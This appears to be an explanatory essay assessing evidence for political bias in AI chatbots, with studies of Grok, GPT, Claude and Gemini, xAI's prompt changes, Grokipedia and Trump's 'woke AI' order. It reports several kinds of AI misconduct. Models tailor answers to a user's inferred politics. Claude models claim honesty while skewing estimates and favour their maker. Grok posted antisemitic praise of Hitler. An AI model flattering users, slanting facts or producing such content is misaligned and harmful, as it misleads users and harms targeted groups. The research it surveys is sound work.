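| Grok 4.3 (SpaceXAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Musk's general claim holds up well here. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, for example, argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. The dispute over the death penalty is about values, so a chatbot that gives only one side is taking a position. On some other topics, as The Decoder points out, the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer may be accurate.

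Gemini, which Musk called racist in 2024, was by far the most likely model to give both sides. It sometimes took this too far. When asked whether the United States should conquer new territory, it was the only model to offer an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) instead used role-play, putting eight models through 20 stories about subjects such as a higher minimum wage or a halfway house in the neighbourhood, with growing pressure to take a side. Three AI judges scored the responses for ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and the researchers combined the scores into a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between about +25 and +39. Grok 4.1 averaged −8, but its scores varied so much from story to story that the average was not statistically distinguishable from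 zero. Elsewhere, the paper gives figures of −18 and −23 for Grok.

Grok leaned slightly left in the *Post*'s test and slightly right in PoliticsBench, but the difference is small. If the *Post* used 30 questions, as its percentages suggest, Grok gave only the left-leaning side in 12 answers and only the right-leaning side in 10. Switching two answers from left to right would have reversed the result. In both tests, Grok gave more right-leaning responses than any other model, and its answers varied a lot by topic. On trans rights, it gave the *Post* only the right-leaning position.

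The tests also used different versions of Grok and measured different things. PoliticsBench treats moral certainty as a right-wing trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing one, so a socialist who spoke bluntly would score as less left-wing. Grok scored highest on certainty and lowest on nuance, and those two traits account for about a third of the gap between Grok and Claude in the published trait scores. Grok also differed in its positions. It was the only model that opposed a higher minimum wage as well as a carbon tax and a halfway house.

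When Khetan and Khetan gave the AI judges a deliberately balanced answer, the judges scored it about 15 points to the left. Measured against that answer, the other seven models are less far left than their scores suggest, and Grok is further right.

### Answers that change with the person asking

A model's score on a political questionnaire might reflect its politics or its prediction of what the questioner wants to hear. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) separated the two using 30,990 responses from six models, not including Grok. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and two sets from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

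All six models leaned left when they had no information about the person asking. On 500 Pew questions that divide the American parties, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence in which the questioner said they were a conservative Republican and wanted the model's view, that share fell to 14–43%, and every model moved right of centre. When the questioner was a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%.

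A plausible explanation for this lopsided response is that the models already answer as if the questioner were progressive, so telling them so changes little. Asked to describe the person behind questions that didn't identify the questioner, the models usually said it was a researcher, pollster or academic. Asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel don't treat these replies as proof of what happens inside the models, and they regard the left lean under ordinary test conditions as real.

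These results count against the idea that companies have given their models a fixed progressive ideology, because a model with a fixed ideology would not change sides after one sentence. But they also raise a concern about honesty, since a model that gives conservatives and progressives different answers to the same question is telling at least some of them what they want to hear.

A model's measured bias also depends on the form of the test. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The released version responded to the political ones with balanced summaries. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from quizzes that make a model agree or disagree. That may explain some results, but not the *Post*'s, because its questions allowed a model to give both sides and GPT-5.5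 rarely did.

### Bias that a single answer doesn't reveal

A model can treat two sides differently without taking either side, which Phan and colleagues call covert political bias. In their main example, GPT-5.5 was asked to attack Christianity and gave a long list of harms, from sexual abuse to colonialism. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack", offered a narrower critique and added that most Muslims are diverse, ordinary people. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so the bias is apparent only when the two are compared.

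The researchers did this for 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and had an AI judge give each model two scores. One measures whether the tone and framing match across a pair. The other measures how helpful the answers are, because a model could otherwise look fair by dodging every question. Two models from Musk's company had the highest and lowest average scores among the leading models, with Grok 4.1 Fast at 67.5% and the newer Grok 4.3 at 48.4%. GPT-5.5 averaged 57.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.6%.

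Phan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reduce the bias in Qwen3-14B. For each training topic, they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. An AI judge gave the highest reward to responses midway between the two and little or none to evasive ones. They used a second set of prompts to reward direct, useful answers. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the model's average score from 36.3% to 78.3%, above every leading model in the comparison. It also brought the model's exchange rates between racial groups closer to 1, although none of the prompts involved weighing lives.

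So this kind of bias is fairly easy to reduce, at least in a small model. The method treats the midpoint between two partisan answers as balanced. That is a sensible target for tone, but when one side has its facts wrong, the midpoint is partly wrong too. Developers who want a truthful model would need to establish the facts separately.

Values can also distort answers to factual questions. In 2026 Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number or, in another version, below it. Most models shifted their estimates towards the number that would trigger the donation. Claude models often repeated in their reasoning that they were being honest while adjusting the figure until it triggered the donation. Qwen models more often admitted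 that they were adjusting it.

On the more realistic question of how likely the AI bubble is to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability to a user thinking of investing in Anthropic, its maker, than to one thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such favouritism.

This comes closer than a slanted answer about taxes to Musk's idea of an AI that lies because of its values. But the values in these experiments were charity, loyalty to a company and a taste for certain leisure activities, not progressive politics. The effects were often small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude, which makes comparisons with other companies' models unfair. In the giraffe test, a tendency to please users may also have affected the answers, because the user seemed to want the donation to go ahead.

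### Where the lean comes from

Grok itself leaned left when xAI launched it. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that tests by the researcher David Rozado classified its "fun mode" as a "Democratic Mainstay", more liberal than the median model. Musk blamed the internet's "woke nonsense". If he was right, a company can end up with a left-leaning chatbot without intending to.

A good deal of evidence supports a shared cause of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable, and suggest overlapping training text as the reason. A Chinese company and an American one produced the two most left-leaning models in the *Post*'s test. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers gave only the left-leaning side. Some companies may also train their models on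 other chatbots' answers, which would spread the same lean.

But the text isn't uniformly progressive. Tam also tested Llama before its fine-tuning, and it completed sentences with the views of whichever side the wording suggested. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people". Later training must therefore affect which of these views a user sees.

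Much of that training relies on human raters, who compare answers and reward the ones they prefer. In Tam's model, this training made the output more neutral, but other researchers have found the opposite. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 18 models in which a preference for Biden over Trump was stronger after this stage, and another in which training for truthfulness itself produced a left lean. The second finding suggests that a truth-seeking model might not have the political leanings Musk expects.

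In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, argues that companies' decisions can shape a chatbot's values. The evidence suggests that companies can deliberately change a chatbot's political lean, even if they did not create it. Rozado moved models to different points on the political spectrum with a small amount of fine-tuning. The clearest sign of a company doing something similar comes from Musk's company and its chatbot, Grok. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes tests of seven chatbots in which only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

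## Is the campaign partisan?

If Grok's politics changed when Washington's did, Musk may object less to political bias in chatbots than to bias he disagrees with. Critics have accused him of this since 2023, before he had his own chatbot. They say he uses "woke" to discredit protections against racism and sexism, and that he pushes Grok towards his own opinions. His dealings with Anthropic also raise the suspicion that he attacks companies because they compete with him.

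### "Woke" as a name for safeguards

Perrigo (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* that Musk's early posts conflated two problems. Language models confidently state false things, and they also repeat the racism and sexism in the internet text they learn from. OpenAI's filters were meant to address the second problem. Musk called them lies, which made an attempt to stop a chatbot from insulting people sound like an attempt to make it deceive them.

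Rumman Chowdhury, who led AI ethics at Twitter until Musk fired her, told Perrigo that Musk's intent was "purely ideological and political". She has an obvious grievance, but the filters addressed a real fault. The Daily Beast described an experiment with a robot that used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to recognise faces. When researchers asked it to pack "the doctor" into a box, it picked women less often than men, and it picked Black men as "criminals" 10% more often than white men.

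Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, told the same outlet that the training text favours "the prevailing culture of the present day" over older views, not Democrats over Republicans, because fewer digital documents exist from the past. This explains where a tilt might come from but doesn't show that there isn't one, since a conservative who prefers some of those older views would still find the chatbot biased.

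In June 2025, Musk said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the text it learns from and then train a new model on the result. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, compared the plan to the rewriting of history in Orwell's *1984*. Marcus argued that Musk had failed to make Grok share his views because every company trains on much the same internet data, and that Musk had therefore decided to change the data. He also doubted that the plan would work, because there is far too much text to edit by hand and a model trained on altered facts might do worse on other tests.

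Yet Marcus also wrote that almost every language model, including Musk's, could be said to have a slight liberal bias. That concession is the best reply to this group of critics. A bias can exist no matter who points it out, and the academic tests found a bias without relying on Musk's claims.

### Musk's influence on Grok's answers

In *Elon Musk vs the woke mind virus*, Slobodian and Tarnoff (2026) argue that Musk built Grok to automate the spread of anti-woke ideas. They cite internal xAI documents that the journalist Grace Kay obtained in February 2025, including guidance for the workers who rate Grok's answers during training. Grok was not supposed to bring up "systemic and institutional" racism without giving evidence or considering other views. If a user asked whether racism against white people was possible, the answer should be a "hard yes". One worker told Kay that xAI seemed to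 be training "the Maga version of ChatGPT", a reference to Donald Trump's slogan.

Both rules are defensible, since asking for evidence is good practice and people can be racist towards anyone. The rules show the political direction in which xAI was pushing Grok, but not whether it pushed Grok past the political center.

The New York Times tried to measure the result in 2025. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using xAI's system prompts from different dates to recreate older versions of the chatbot. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (summarised in FlowingData, 2025).

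Some changes to Grok followed complaints from Musk. In June, a user on X objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Under the 6 July prompt, Grok's answer to the Times was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The first answer is about deaths and the second is about incidents, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the second used the measure that suited Musk's side.

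Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts another change. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and overnight the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his own causes. The question has no factual answer, so Musk had replaced one opinion with another.

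The political instructions xAI gave its public Grok chatbot seem to have moved it away from the middle. The Times found that a version xAI sold to businesses without those instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Musk could defend the instructions as correcting a tilt in the data. On 13 July he wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain of left-wing bullshit" and a much smaller right-wing one, in a post that Maginative reproduced. Such a tilt would justify pushing Grok to the right only until it reached the middle.

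### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 8 July, Grok linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) collected these posts.

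xAI apologised and attributed the posts to a faulty update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It then tested the instructions to find the ones responsible, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced its account. One instruction told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too eager to please".

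That account only partly supports the critics, because the wish to make Grok engaging contributed along with the wish to make it anti-woke. xAI evidently did not think the published line about politically incorrect claims was the main cause, since it launched Grok 4 on 9 July with a version of that line still in place. Still, Musk had warned that training an AI to be politically correct would make it dangerous, and an instruction to offend the politically correct helped produce Grok's praise for Hitler.

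xAI's control over Grok was also imprecise in these episodes. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that in the Times's test, the first update after the posts moved Grok's answers sharply left, and xAI reversed the move within days. In February 2025 an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI said that Musk had no part in this. In May someone at xAI changed the prompt so that Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about subjects such as baseball. The company said it had not authorised the change.

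### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Within days of Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

Musk probably did not instruct Grok to do this, although it looked that way. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the search and read the system prompt, which did not mention Musk's views. He guessed that the model had identified xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and inferred that it should give Musk's opinion. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it gave a long answer with arguments for both sides. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025)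 found that Grok cited Musk on certain questions, such as whether to colonise Mars, but not on most. xAI confirmed Willison's explanation on 15 July and told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

A later study, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026), suggests that Grok's treatment of users has become more one-sided. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which otherwise identical users revealed different politics. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), Grok 3's answers, when it took a position, averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Five months later, Grok 4.3 gave liberals answers near or below the middle of the scale but still agreed with strong conservatives (0.83). GPT was one-sided in the other direction, agreeing with strong liberals and offering conservatives a compromise.

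Grok's answers on climate change are stronger evidence against Musk's claim about truth-seeking. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user. Its score fell to 6.78 with strong sceptics, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. The scores of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral hardly changed. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI had intended any of this.

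### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grokipedia's articles differed most from Wikipedia's on controversial topics, where they also used more low-quality sources.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. Four models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased on average, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

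The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia's favoured politicians from parties that support gay rights. Musk's complaint about Wikipedia therefore has some basis, but his replacement is more slanted. However, no human readers checked the models' ratings, and the models differed widely in strictness. Claude rated only a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral.

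In November 2026, Koch and Posztos reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, which compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a classifier to estimate whether each sentence's author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biography read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, the biographies' apparent conservative slant rose with the politician's own conservatism about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia may simply describe each politician the way that politician's supporters would.

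Koch and Posztos also looked for favouritism towards Republicans in races where Musk's political group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000. They found no significant difference between these Republicans and those in comparable races without its money. The test included only 27 such politicians and could have missed a small effect, but the result is some evidence against the idea that Musk uses Grokipedia to reward his allies.

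### xAI's defence

After the "white genocide" episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and did so, which let reporters spot the July line about politically incorrect claims. But xAI has disclosed little about its training data or how it fine-tunes the model, as The Decoder noted. Kay's documents concern that part of the process.

The company also argues that the results favor Grok. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) quotes an xAI spokesperson calling Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk made a narrower claim, writing that Grok was the only AI that "doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land". In screenshots on X, Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude said yes, and Gemini called the question complex. In other screenshots, Grok said that Trump was not racist and that he had been right to attack Iran.

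These examples don't show that Grok seeks the truth. All three answers please the same side, and the flat "no" about stolen land merely asserts one side of a dispute that depends on what counts as theft. The answers also fall short of xAI's own earlier standard, by which Gemini gave the better answer. The Grok 4 prompt that *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces allowed the model to ignore a demand for a particular format on subjective political questions and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

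### Musk and Anthropic

Musk's attacks on Anthropic are the best test of whether he is protecting a business. In January 2026, Anthropic cut off xAI's access to Claude. Musk said this was "not good for their karma" but also praised Claude's coding. On 12 February, Anthropic announced it had raised $30 billion, and Musk replied, "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men." He called this "misanthropic and evil" and told the company to fix it, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. In the blogger's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 put white lives far below Black ones, which fits part of the accusation, but it put South Asian lives highest.

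The relationship then changed quickly. Musk's company and Anthropic made a data-centre deal in May. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* that in July Musk said "I was clearly wrong" about Anthropic. He was talking about its competitive strength, and added that no other company had released a model as good as its latest. He did not retract his charge that Claude hates white people, and it is unclear whether he ever has. On 7 October he announced that Grok Bot, his company's AI agent, would use Claude Opus 5.5 for some tasks. He explained in the post, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, that it would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome".

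This is hard to reconcile with what Musk says about danger. If a model's hatred of whole groups could one day kill people, it is odd to use that model in an agent that carries out tasks on its own computer. He might answer that a biased model can still write good code, or that newer versions of Claude are better, but he has not explained the change.

Business interest doesn't explain the whole campaign, though. Musk first called woke AI deadly in December 2022, three months before he founded xAI, and he has repeatedly undercut his own product by calling it too woke. Some of his harshest critics also doubt the commercial motive. Chowdhury said in 2023 that there was "no good business reason" for what he was doing, and Slobodian and Tarnoff argue that he did not buy Twitter for short-term profit. Rivalry probably affects whom Musk attacks and when more than it affects what he believes.

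### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the chatbots that the government buys. It does not name any company, but its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that said misgendering someone was wrong even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Both examples match the complaints about Gemini.

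Trump's executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The other is neutrality, which bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the wording and notes an exception for national security. Allowing judgments that users can readily see may leave a large loophole, because a company that publishes a slanted system prompt could argue that it complies.

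The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) describes the order as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order* reports Chowdhury's fear that companies would rework their training data to follow the party line; she pointed to Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's. Critics could also point to a double standard. WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* contrasts conservative activists' anger over Gemini with right-wing commentators' muted response to Grok's antisemitic posts.

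Trump's order uses Musk's favourite phrase, but there is no good evidence that Musk was involved in it. Axios credits its design to two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, and Musk and Trump had publicly attacked each other the month before. WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* reports that xAI called Trump's AI announcements a "positive step" but did not respond when a reporter asked how the order would affect Grok.

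The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Trump's plan in early 2026 to ban Anthropic from federal use came from a separate dispute over the company's refusal of Pentagon demands. It is unclear whether any agency has rejected a chatbot for breaking the neutrality rule, or has tested Grok against it.
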